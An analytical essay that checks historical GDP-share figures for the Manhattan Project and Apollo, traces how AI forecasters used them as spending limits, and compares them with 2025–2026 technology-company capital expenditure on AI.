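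Apollo had much less in common with a building program. In Stine's breakdown, the largest items were the Saturn V rockets at $6.4 billion, the command and service modules at $3.7 billion and the lunar modules at $2.2 billion. Each rocket flew only once, and a company would treat single-use equipment as a running cost. The Manhattan Project is a better match for AI capital expenditure than Apollo, and its comparable share of GDP is somewhat below the 0.4 percent that people quote.

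### Where the 1 percent figure came from

Carey wrote that the United States had spent 1 percent of annual GDP on the Manhattan Project, and in a footnote called this "peak spending". As evidence, the footnote cites a passage from Greg Allen and Taniel Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), but the figure there is for the project's total cost over three years, $2 billion, which "comprised nearly 1% of 1945 U.S. GDP".

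GDP in 1945 was about $228 billion, and $2 billion is 0.88 percent of it, but the $2 billion was spent over three years. Dividing it by the combined GDP of 1943, 1944 and 1945, about $656 billion, gives an average of 0.3 percent a year. By treating the cumulative figure as a yearly one, Carey made the peak look about two and a half times as high as it was.

The mistake is easy to miss because several correct figures for the Manhattan Project are also near 1 percent. Its peak-year share of federal outlays was 1.0 percent, so a reader glancing at Stine's table could think it confirms Carey's claim. The project also cost about 0.65 percent of what the United States spent on the Second World War, based on Brookings estimates of $21.6 billion for the bomb and about $3.3 trillion for the war in 1996 dollars.

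Carey's footnote also puts spending on nuclear weapons in general at 4.5 percent of GDP "for several years following" the war, a figure with a similar problem. It appears to come from multiplying two numbers in the passage from Allen and Chan. Nuclear weapons averaged 30 percent of defense spending from 1947 to 1952, and defense spending was 15 percent of GDP in 1952. But the 15 percent is for a single year, in the middle of the Korean War. In the late 1940s defense spending was closer to 5 percent of GDP, and 30 percent of that is 1.5 percent of GDP.

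That corrected figure is still well above the Manhattan Project's peak. The United States seems to have spent a larger share of its economy on nuclear weapons after it had the bomb than while it was developing it. But the later figure probably includes aircraft and other means of delivery, so the two aren't directly comparable.

### Where the 2.2 percent figure came from

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser 2022), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a much higher number for Apollo. It puts the program's "annual expense" at 2.2 percent of GDP and converts this to about $450 billion in today's money. Endnote 14 cites Stine's report for the figure, but in Stine's table 2.2 percent is Apollo's share of federal outlays, and the share of GDP is in the next column.

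The figure of 2.2 percent of GDP can't be right, because that would have been about $18 billion in 1966, nearly as much as Stine gives for all fourteen years of the program. The phrase "annual expense" is also misleading, since even the correct share applies only to the peak year.

Using 0.4 percent instead of 2.2 percent lowers the $450 billion to about $80 billion. The correction makes little difference to Lohn and Musser's argument because costs in their projection double every 3.4 months, so the largest AI model would have passed Apollo's yearly cost only about eight months before the October 2024 date they calculated. The error matters more when the 2.2 percent figure is cited on its own as a precedent, because spending that share of GDP each year would pay for a trillion-dollar cluster in less than two years.

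### How fast the budgets rose and fell

Neither project stayed at its peak for long. For Apollo, the NASA appropriations table that both Stine and Carey cite lists funding by fiscal year. The shares below divide each fiscal year's funding by GDP for the same-numbered calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Apollo appropriation | GDP | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $0.2 billion | $605 billion | 0.03% |
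| 1963 | $0.6 billion | $640 billion | 0.09% |
| 1964 | $2.3 billion | $685 billion | 0.34% |
| 1965 | $2.6 billion | $745 billion | 0.35% |
| 1966 | $3.0 billion | $815 billion | 0.37% |
| 1967 | $2.9 billion | $860 billion | 0.34% |
| 1968 | $2.6 billion | $940 billion | 0.28% |
| 1969 | $2.0 billion | $1,020 billion | 0.20% |
| 1970 | $1.7 billion | $1,075 billion | 0.16% |
| 1971 | $0.9 billion | $1,165 billion | 0.08% |
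| 1972 | $0.6 billion | $1,280 billion | 0.05% |
| 1973 | $0.1 billion | $1,425 billion | 0.01% |

Apollo's appropriation grew more than tenfold between 1962 and 1964, then stayed between 0.34 and 0.37 percent of GDP for four years. By fiscal 1970, the year of the first landing, it was less than half its peak share. It averaged about 0.16 percent over the fourteen years.

Manhattan Project spending rose and fell faster than Apollo's. Statista's account begins in August 1942, and spending peaked about two years later, a year before the first test explosion. It fell through 1945, and by 1946 it was about a third of its 1944 level. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947. The project's $2.19 billion was about 0.2 percent of U.S. GDP over those five years, half the peak-year share.

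So neither program sustained spending at 0.4 percent of GDP. Apollo sustained a slightly lower share for about four years, and the Manhattan Project had no sustained level of spending. This matters for any calculation that treats the peak share as available every year, as Berg and Ho's budget for an AI Manhattan Project does. Fourteen years at Apollo's peak share would add up to more than 5 percent of one year's GDP, whereas its actual appropriations add up to about 2.3 percent.

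Spending on both the Manhattan Project and Apollo peaked during preparations and fell once most of the equipment was built. Spending on a single training cluster would probably follow a similar pattern, with most of the money spent before the main training run. Spending across the AI industry has not fallen this way so far, because companies start on a larger cluster as soon as they finish one. The postwar nuclear weapons program may be a better precedent for this continued spending than the Manhattan Project.

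### Converting the costs to today's money

Adjusting these projects' costs for inflation gives very different present-day figures from taking the same share of today's GDP. The table below applies both methods to the peak years. The inflation adjustment uses the price increases up to 2008 implied by Stine's figures (about tenfold since the Manhattan Project and fivefold since Apollo), plus a further increase of a little over 40 percent from 2008 to 2024. American GDP in 2024 was about $29 trillion.

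| | Spending at the time | Adjusted for inflation, 2024 | Same share of GDP, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | $0.9 billion | $13 billion | $117 billion |
| Apollo, 1966 | $3.0 billion | $22 billion | $108 billion |

Adjusting for inflation and scaling by share of GDP give present-day costs that differ by a factor of nine for the Manhattan Project and five for Apollo. The gap is wider for the Manhattan Project because the economy has had longer to grow since then. Apollo's peak year cost considerably more than the Manhattan Project's after adjusting for inflation, but the Manhattan Project's peak year took a slightly larger share of GDP.

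Share of GDP and inflation-adjusted cost are both valid measures, but they suit different arguments. Share of GDP is the right measure for arguing that a country could afford a large AI project, because a richer country can give up more. Adjusting for inflation is better for arguing that AI companies already use more resources than the people who built the bomb. By that standard, a $13 billion data center matches the Manhattan Project's most expensive year. The inflation-adjusted cost of the old project is not comparable with AI's share of GDP.

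Even the inflation adjustment depends on the choice of price index. Brookings gives the Manhattan Project's cost through 1945 as $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. Stine gives almost the same number for the whole project in 2008 dollars, although prices rose by about 30 percent between 1996 and 2008 and Stine counts an extra year. Stine used the price index for GDP, and Brookings must have used one that rose faster. Wellerstein started from the same $1.89 billion as Brookings and calculated $30 billion in 2012 dollars, using an index based on production-line labor, which seemed the best fit for a project that was mostly construction.

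Apollo's cost in today's dollars also depends on the choice of price index. Dreier's figure of $326 billion for the whole lunar effort in 2024 prices implies that costs rose almost twelvefold. At the inflation rate implied by Stine's figures, the total would be closer to $200 billion. Dreier's larger figure is consistent with an index of aerospace costs, which have risen faster than prices in general.

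Another comparison uses each project's total cost. Dreier's figure for a lunar effort of the same relative size in 2020 is $717 billion, about 3.4 percent of that year's GDP. The same share of 2024 GDP is a little under $1 trillion, so a trillion-dollar cluster would be about as large, relative to the economy, as everything the United States spent on reaching the Moon. The Manhattan Project cost about 1 percent of a year's GDP in total, which would be around $300 billion in 2024. Comparing totals makes the precedent look stronger than comparing peak-year shares does, but the lunar effort took more than a decade, far longer than a company could take to build a cluster.

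Comparing physical quantities avoids the problem of price indexes. About 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, according to the discussion under Wellerstein's article, or roughly one in a thousand Americans. Oak Ridge used about 0.9 percent of the country's electricity, according to the physicist Cameron Reed's review of the electricity records, not the one-seventh often claimed. Aschenbrenner's 100-gigawatt cluster would need about a fifth of American generation, more than twenty times Oak Ridge's share, and a 40-gigawatt cluster would need about nine times that share. The trillion-dollar cluster is therefore much further from the historical precedent in electricity than in money.

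### Numerators and denominators

The table below shows the numerator and denominator of each published percentage. Only the rows that give a share of GDP for a single year belong in a comparison of peak-year shares. This excludes Carey's 1 percent and Lohn and Musser's 2.2 percent, however they are labeled.

| Published figure | Source | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, Manhattan Project | Stine | Peak-year spending, about $0.9 billion | GDP of that year (1944, not 1946) |
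| 0.4%, Apollo | Stine | Apollo funding in fiscal 1966, $3.0 billion | GDP of that year |
| About 0.5%, NASA | Carey | NASA funding in fiscal 1966, $4.5 billion | GDP of 1966, $815 billion |
| 0.7–0.8%, NASA | Office of Management and Budget series | NASA outlays in fiscal 1966, about $5.9 billion | GDP of 1966, calendar or fiscal year |
| Nearly 1%, Manhattan Project | Allen and Chan | Three years of spending, $2 billion | GDP of 1945 alone |
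| 1%, Manhattan Project, as "peak spending" | Carey | The same three years of spending | GDP of 1945 alone |
| 1.0%, Manhattan Project | Stine | Peak-year spending, about $0.9 billion | Federal outlays, about $91 billion |
| 2.2%, Apollo | Stine | Apollo funding in fiscal 1966, $3.0 billion | Federal outlays, about $135 billion |
| 2.2%, Apollo, as a share of GDP | Lohn and Musser | The same Apollo funding | Federal outlays, mislabeled as GDP |
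| 4.5%, all nuclear weapons | Carey | 30% of defense spending, the average for 1947–1952 | GDP, using defense's 15% share in 1952 alone |

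## How earlier forecasters turned GDP shares into limits and budgets

Forecasters were using historical shares of GDP years before Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*. Carey and later Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, treated 1 percent of GDP as the most anyone would pay to train one AI system. Lohn and Musser used the cost of Apollo to show that a trend could not last. After Aschenbrenner's essay, Berg and Ho asked what the United States could build if it spent the same share of GDP on AI as it had on the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

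| Forecast | Share of US GDP | Amount | What the share does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | 1% | $200 billion | Caps the cost of one experiment |
| Cotra, 2020 | 1% | About $240 billion in 2025, then growing with GDP | Caps the cost of one training run |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | 2.2% (in error) | $450 billion | Marks a cost that nobody would pay |
| Berg and Ho, 2025 | 0.4% or 0.8% | $122 billion or $244 billion a year | Sets the budget of a national project |

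### Carey's limit on one experiment

In 2018, OpenAI published an analysis showing that the computation used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling about every 3.5 months. Carey asked how long anyone could afford this growth. The answer depends on how fast the cost of the largest experiment is rising, what that experiment costs now, and the most anyone would pay.

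Computation grew about tenfold a year, while the hardware price of a given amount of it fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey calculated that costs were therefore rising a little more slowly than computation, tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

The largest experiment at the time was AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go. Carey estimated its cost at $10 million. DeepMind used hardware worth up to $35 million, but other projects used it too. Renting the chips at Google's public prices would also have cost about $35 million, perhaps ten times what Google itself paid.

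For the limit, Carey chose the richest possible buyer, the US government, and assumed that it would spend at most 1 percent of GDP, or $200 billion, on one experiment. (This share is about two and a half times the Manhattan Project's real peak.) The time left is then:

years left = years per tenfold rise in cost × log<sub>10</sub>(limit ÷ current cost)

The limit is 20,000 times the starting cost, or 4.3 orders of magnitude. At Carey's two rates, costs would take 4.9 or 6.0 years to grow that much, so even the US government would have reached the limit between mid-2023 and mid-2024.

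Private companies would have reached their spending limit sooner. Amazon and Google each spent around $20 billion a year on research and development, and Carey assumed that one company could put at most that much into one experiment. This is 3.3 orders of magnitude above the starting cost, so private companies could keep up with the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years, a prediction Carey thought was bold. Chips a thousand times cheaper than expected would add three or four years. For the trend to continue for much more than a decade, the economy would have to grow tenfold every year.

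Carey's footnote makes a small error by using 0.97 orders of magnitude as the yearly growth in computation. Computation grew tenfold every 0.97 years, which is 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. With the correct rate, costs would reach the government's limit after 4.5 to 5.5 years. Because costs rise so fast, lowering that limit from 1 percent of GDP to 0.4 percent would bring the date forward by only about another half a year.

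The trend ended long before spending came near either limit. At Carey's rates, the largest experiment of mid-2020 would have cost several hundred million dollars. GPT-3, the best-known model of that year, cost about $4.6 million by an estimate that Lohn and Musser consider realistic. That is less than half of Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive training run is in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Carey's limit for the government is still hundreds of times higher.

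Carey had called the limits upper bounds and thought the trend might end sooner, so the forecast was correct. But it gave only the latest date the trend could end, and companies chose to spend far less than the limits.

These costs are also lower than the price of the hardware. Epoch AI counts only energy and the depreciation of the chips during a training run as the cost of that run. If a $10 billion cluster loses its value evenly over four years, a 100-day run on it costs about $680 million before energy. On the same assumptions, a $200 billion run would need a cluster worth nearly $3 trillion. A limit of 1 percent of GDP on a training run is therefore much looser than the same limit on a cluster, so Carey's limit on a run can't be compared directly with the trillion-dollar price of Aschenbrenner's cluster.

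### Cotra's ceiling and the 2022 tournament

Cotra's 2020 report forecast when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI, which would change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation the training would take by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation in a human brain, which is why people call the report "Bio Anchors". The date then depended on hardware prices, progress in algorithms, and how much developers would spend on one training run.

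Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, which required spending to double every six months. For later years, she worked backward from an estimate for 2040. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and the largest technology companies were worth close to $1 trillion. She thought such a company might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value for a promising enough project, which would raise another $100 billion to $500 billion. Because a whole project might cost two to ten times as much as the computation for its final training run, she settled on $100 billion for that run in 2040. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collects the passages that explain her reasoning.

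Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years in the text but used 2.5 in the model.

Cotra used the historical projects only at the end of her calculation. According to Hadshar, she put the Manhattan Project's total cost at about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and Apollo's at about 3.6 percent, spread over its four peak years. These totals average 0.3 and 0.9 percent a year, and both are higher than the official budgets support. Cotra assumed that spending on one training run could reach about 1 percent of the largest country's GDP and would then grow only as fast as that economy, at 3 percent a year.

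This ceiling has almost no effect on the first two decades of the forecast. Spending starts at $1 billion in 2025, doubles every 2.5 years, and reaches 1 percent of American GDP in about 2047. It would reach a ceiling of 0.4 percent about four years earlier. The model gives roughly even odds that the necessary computation will be affordable by 2050, so the ceiling mainly affects the probabilities it assigns to later dates.

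In an online discussion, a commenter asked why the ceiling should depend on one country's GDP, since the builders would probably be multinational companies whose fortunes depend on the world economy. The commenter thought that using world GDP might allow two or three more doublings, or four to six more years of growth. World GDP is about four times American GDP, which would allow two doublings. The commenter added that companies have less money than a country but could put a larger fraction of it into one project, because they don't have to pay for armies or pensions. On balance, the commenter thought 1 percent seemed about right.

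Cotra replied that she had considered world GDP, but then wanted to lower the percentage because people coordinate less well across the world than within a nation. She chose national GDP because there were more past projects to compare with. That is a practical reason and doesn't show that spending would stop at that level.

Cotra also proposed a better method, which was to estimate how much a transformative model would add to the world economy and how much of that its developer could keep, then work out how much a rational company would invest. The commenter doubted that investment decisions would be rational, since a wealthy owner might fund AI out of altruism or curiosity. Cotra thought companies were more likely to spend too little, because they might be unable to raise enough capital.

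In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to forecast the same kind of spending. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, and about 30 of them answered this question. Their median forecast for the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Their forecasts for later years implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050. Even their high-end forecasts implied only about $1 billion by then. The tournament's experts began with much higher numbers but lowered them after discussion.

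Hadshar found that the 2024 forecast was already wrong by 2023. Many participants had started from the cost at the time, around $10 million, and applied a modest multiplier. They expected cheaper chips, better algorithms and a shortage of training data to keep costs down.

One team also cited Carey, observing that the old trend would reach $200 billion in 2023 or 2024, more than the largest companies could pay. The team gave this as a reason to expect low spending, but that doesn't follow. Carey had shown that costs could not keep rising tenfold every year or so, but they could still rise a hundredfold from $10 million without coming near the limit.

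Putting the superforecasters' low numbers into Cotra's model moved its median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090, and the slow growth they forecast in spending was the largest single cause. The tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress more generally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results AI achieved on four benchmarks, while experts in the relevant fields had given 24.6 percent. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple extrapolation of current trends.

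Cotra's numbers were much closer. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judged her "pretty close" on both willingness to spend and hardware prices. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which improved by about 200 percent a year instead of the 30 percent she had assumed. When another reviewer put measured growth rates into a successor to her model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

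Her forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was too high, but probably by less than a factor of ten. She had become less confident in it in 2022, when technology stocks fell. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected developers to come close to that amount in 2024.

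Alexander's verdict concerns spending growth. Nobody has tested the 1 percent ceiling yet, but that may happen earlier than Cotra expected. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months for the largest AI models*, found costs growing much faster than she assumed for the years after 2025. If a run costs $500 million in 2026 and costs keep doubling every eight months, a run will cost 1 percent of American GDP in about 2032, fifteen years earlier than in her model.

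### Lohn and Musser's broken trend

Lohn and Musser extended the same OpenAI trend as Carey, in which computation doubled every 3.4 months. They measured computation in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the number of operations a computer performs in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second, and it cost about $450 on Google's rented chips. The trend implied that by the end of 2021 a model would need a million petaFLOPS-days, which would cost $450 million. If prices stayed constant, the cost would then pass four benchmarks.

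| Benchmark | Cost | Date on the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US laser laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| Apollo, one year at the share they used | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| Everything the United States produces in a year | US GDP | June 2026 |

The Apollo date follows from a thousandfold increase in cost, from $450 million to $450 billion, which is ten doublings and takes 34 months at 3.4 months each. Cheaper chips would have made little difference. Even if the computation a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still have passed US GDP in May 2027.

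They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. Nobody would spend a year's GDP on a model, and even spending as much as the search for the Higgs boson cost seemed improbable in the near term. The supply of chips supported the same conclusion. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centers each year, which was probably an overestimate, and that by the end of 2025 one model on the trend would need every data center chip for three years. If they had undercounted the chips by a factor of ten, the trend would have reached that point only a year later.

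They were right that the trend would break. It may already have been breaking as they wrote, since GPT-3 was below the trend line and a planned trillion-parameter model would have been a year behind the trend. No training run had cost $3.5 billion by October 2022, or even by July 2026.

They were less accurate about what would follow. They expected developers to rely on better algorithms and specialized applications, with "more modest increases in compute", but training compute kept growing rapidly. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, and the largest model by mid-2025, xAI's Grok 3, took about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, according to Berg and Ho. That is about a 1,300-fold increase in five years, or a doubling every six months. Even so, Grok 3's training compute was a thousandth of what the old trend predicted for 2025.

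Lohn and Musser also underestimated what one company would pay. They described $2 billion for a very large model as a high price that a nation-state could afford. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, more than the cost of the National Ignition Facility. Only about $500 million went to the final training runs of its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, which Lohn and Musser's calculation left out.

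If a cost trend leads to an unaffordable price, growth must slow, but the price alone doesn't show by how much. A slower trend can continue for years before it reaches the same limit. If costs double every eight months, they take more than six and a half years to rise from $450 million to $450 billion, instead of less than three.

### Berg and Ho's national budget

Berg and Ho calculated that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would equal $122 billion in 2025, and that NASA's peak share during Apollo, about 0.8 percent, would equal $244 billion. They then worked out the largest training run that $244 billion a year for three years could pay for.

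| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending each year | $244 billion | $244 billion |
| Fraction spent on hardware | 0.8 | $195 billion |
| Three years of purchases, with price-performance rising 30% a year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 | Equivalent to $779 billion at first-year prices |
| Operations per second for each dollar, in 16-bit arithmetic | 2.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> per second |
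| Length of the run | 100 days | 1.5 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations |
| Fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve | 0.4 | 5.9 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| Gain from using 8-bit arithmetic | 2 | 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> |

The result is nearly 6,000 times the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4. Using the Manhattan Project's share, which is half as large, halves both the budget and the computation. A limit on a fast trend is much less sensitive to the historical percentage, since halving the share in Carey's formula moves the date by about four or five months.

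Berg and Ho checked this by counting chips. They started with the AI hardware American companies already owned, worth about $99 billion after depreciation, and added about $230 billion a year by extrapolating Nvidia's sales and assuming that the American share stayed the same. The total came to about 27 million H100-equivalents, which they estimated could perform about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations in 100 days. However, using the 8-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization from the first calculation gives about 1.9 × 10<sup>29</sup>, close to their headline estimate of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> by the end of 2027.

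The chip count also shows that the project's advantage would come from putting hardware under one organization, since private industry was already on course to buy about as much as the government could with an Apollo-sized budget. Berg and Ho thought this consolidation would multiply the largest developer's computing power by four or five even if total investment didn't rise. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. Merging those developers would therefore give the project at most three to five times what OpenAI had. To get more, the project would have to take chips from cloud customers and other companies.

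Berg and Ho estimated that the 27 million units would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7. Power companies were already planning to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first, to get equipment sooner. The power plants might cost about $8 billion, a small part of the budget. Berg and Ho concluded that the project would run short of chips before electricity.

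Berg and Ho's power estimate is probably too low. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 27 million H100s would need about 38 gigawatts with cooling. Berg and Ho assumed that efficiency would improve by 40 percent a year, but they also assumed 40 percent utilization and seem to have reduced the power in proportion. Chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed normally draw much more than 40 percent of their peak power, because they use energy while moving data and waiting for it. Without the reduction for utilization, the estimate is 18.5 gigawatts, about twice the planned gas capacity. The project could still spread its chips across several sites, but a single site would be much harder to supply than they suggested.

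They gave other reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan might trigger such a project, but it would also cut off the supply of chips. Buying so much hardware at once would raise its price. Developers normally test their methods on progressively larger training runs, which takes time regardless of funding. This may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected.

Nobody can check the forecast unless a government attempts the project. If a government started paying in January 2027, three years of purchases would run to the end of 2029. By then the industry may be close to the same scale without the project, since Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the computation of those of 2025 and require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Money alone would not be enough to finish by the end of 2027, because the government would also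 have to take over chips that companies have already bought.

### What a past share can establish

A project's cost is usually limited either by what the work needs or by what its backers are willing to pay, and its share of GDP doesn't show which. The Manhattan Project's cost was limited mostly by what the work needed. The bomb took only about 1 percent of federal spending in 1944, so the government could have found the money if enriching uranium had cost twice as much. The project's 0.4 percent of GDP is therefore a minimum for what the United States could have spent, and forecasters have no evidence for treating it as a maximum.

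Apollo's peak share of GDP may be closer than the Manhattan Project's to the most that voters would accept for such a project, because Congress funded Apollo in peacetime and soon cut NASA's budget. But that limit would apply to reaching the Moon, which brought in almost no income. A company that expects to sell its product has different reasons to spend, and may spend much less or much more.

The evidence so far doesn't show where the real limit on spending is. The most expensive run has cost a few thousandths of 1 percent of GDP, which is too far below the limit that Carey and Cotra used to test it. The exact limit matters little to Carey's argument or to Lohn and Musser's, because a trend that multiplies costs tenfold every year will soon pass any reasonable number. It matters more to Cotra's forecast, because she used it to predict how much developers would be able to spend for decades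 after reaching it.

A precedent shows that spending such a share of GDP is possible, but not that anyone will do it. The superforecasters had the same historical examples as Cotra, and some mentioned the Manhattan Project as a reason spending might rise, but their median for 2024 was about a thirtieth of her figure for 2025.

Berg and Ho's budget can't be evidence of that either, since they assume the money would be available. Their budget isn't directly comparable with the earlier limits. Three years at $244 billion would buy $732 billion of hardware and buildings. If these lasted four years, a 100-day run would use up about $50 billion of their value. Spending nearly twice the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP for three years would therefore produce a training run costing only a quarter of Carey's limit.

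Starting from expected income, as Cotra suggests, would give a better estimate of how much a company might spend. Suppose a developer expects a new model to add 1 percent to world output, or about $1.1 trillion a year, and expects to keep a tenth of that itself. Its income over three years would be $330 billion, which could justify a project costing 1 percent of American GDP. If it expected to keep only a thousandth, its income over three years would be $3.3 billion, and the same project would make a huge loss.

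## What technology companies spent in 2025 and 2026 as a share of GDP

Technology companies now spend a larger share of GDP than either the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta expect their capital expenditure for 2026 to total between $720 billion and $740 billion, about 2.2 percent of American GDP. The two government programs each peaked at about 0.4 percent.

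Estimates based on official investment statistics are lower, at 0.8 percent of GDP for AI in early 2026 and 1.3 percent by the third quarter. The buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because American companies import most of their chips and servers. These figures can all be right, since they cover different purchases, places and months. But how accurate Aschenbrenner's forecast of total AI investment looks depends on which one is used.

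### Spending by company

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Microsoft's figures in the table below come from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Amounts marked "about" are calculations from growth rates, totals and guidance.

| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | First nine months of 2026 | Guidance for 2026 | Guidance as a share of US GDP |
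|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $36 billion | $78.7 billion | about $178 billion | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Alphabet | about $24 billion | $51.4 billion | $132.0 billion | $195–205 billion | 0.6% |
| Microsoft | about $35 billion | $45.2 billion | about $120 billion | $170 billion | 0.5% |
| Meta | about $19 billion | $34.9 billion | $85.8 billion | $135–145 billion | 0.4% |
| Total | about $114 billion | $210 billion | over $515 billion | $720–740 billion | 2.2% |

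Fitzgerald's figures imply a total of about $250 billion for all of 2024. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) adds Oracle to the four companies and finds that the combined capex of all five rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025.

The GDP figures for converting these amounts into shares come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* gives $29.3 trillion for 2024 and $30.8 trillion for 2025. The quarterly series in BEA's *Gross Domestic Product* reaches an annual rate of $32.5 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that current-dollar GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent in the third quarter, which brings it to about $33.0 trillion. If it grows as fast in the fourth quarter,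 GDP for 2026 will be about $32.7 trillion.

The four companies spent about 0.9 percent of GDP in 2024 and plan to spend about 2.2 percent in 2026. The 2026 share is more than five times the peak-year share of the Manhattan Project or Apollo, and about three times NASA's total share in 1966. A project that took 0.4 percent of GDP would cost about $130 billion today, which the four companies spend every eight weeks at their third-quarter pace.

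Each of the four companies alone plans to spend at least as large a share of GDP as either the Manhattan Project or Apollo did in its peak year. Amazon's $220 billion is close to the $244 billion a year in Berg and Ho's hypothetical national AI project, although Amazon's figure also includes spending on warehouses.

The spending also rose during the year, from about $133 billion in the first quarter to $172 billion in the second and $210 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure is $840 billion at an annual rate, or 2.5 percent of GDP. In January the companies' guidance for 2026, including an estimate for Microsoft, totaled at least $640 billion, and by July the total had risen to between $720 billion and $745 billion. In October Microsoft lowered its guidance by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data center capacity to it.

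Amazon's guidance of $220 billion for the year seems inconsistent with its spending so far. It spent about $178 billion in nine months, which would leave only about $42 billion for the fourth quarter, little more than half of what it spent in the third. This is probably because Amazon's guidance covers cash spending, while Fitzgerald also counts finance leases, long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies may well finish the year above $740 billion.

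None of the four has given a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Alphabet has also signed agreements committing it to $924 billion of future purchases, including infrastructure, inventory and energy. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, which would require growth of about 37 percent, less than half the current pace. The market research firm TrendForce also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies, and forecasts capex for all nine of $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

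### An estimate from the national accounts

The national accounts record investment inside the United States by any company, so they leave out what companies spend abroad. Epoch AI uses them to estimate how much of this domestic investment is for AI, adding up spending on servers, data center buildings and networking equipment.

Servers are the largest part. BEA publishes business investment in computers and peripheral equipment, but this category includes office laptops as well as AI servers. Epoch AI therefore extends the 2015 to 2022 trend in the category's share of GDP to the present and attributes everything above the trend to AI. If the trend implied that businesses would now spend 0.5 percent of GDP on computers, and they actually spent 0.9 percent, the extra 0.4 percent would be attributed to AI.

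The Census Bureau surveys construction spending every month and reports data centers separately. For its construction figure, Epoch AI averages the monthly amounts for each quarter and counts all of this spending, without subtracting a trend.

Spending on networking is harder to estimate because BEA's category for communications equipment also includes telephone networks and office systems. Epoch AI starts from Arista, which makes network switches. Arista gets about 91 percent of its switch revenue from data centers and has about 19 percent of the world market for data center Ethernet switches. Dividing its data center revenue by its market share gives a world market with an annual rate of about $36 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI assigns 70 percent of this, about $25 billion, to the United States, then adds an estimate for InfiniBand, a competing technology that Nvidia sells.

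These parts add up to about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, or about $255 billion at an annual rate. Counting all business investment in computers, instead of only the part above trend, raises the total to about 1.5 percent, or about $480 billion. By this method, nearly half of American investment in computing infrastructure would have happened without the AI boom.

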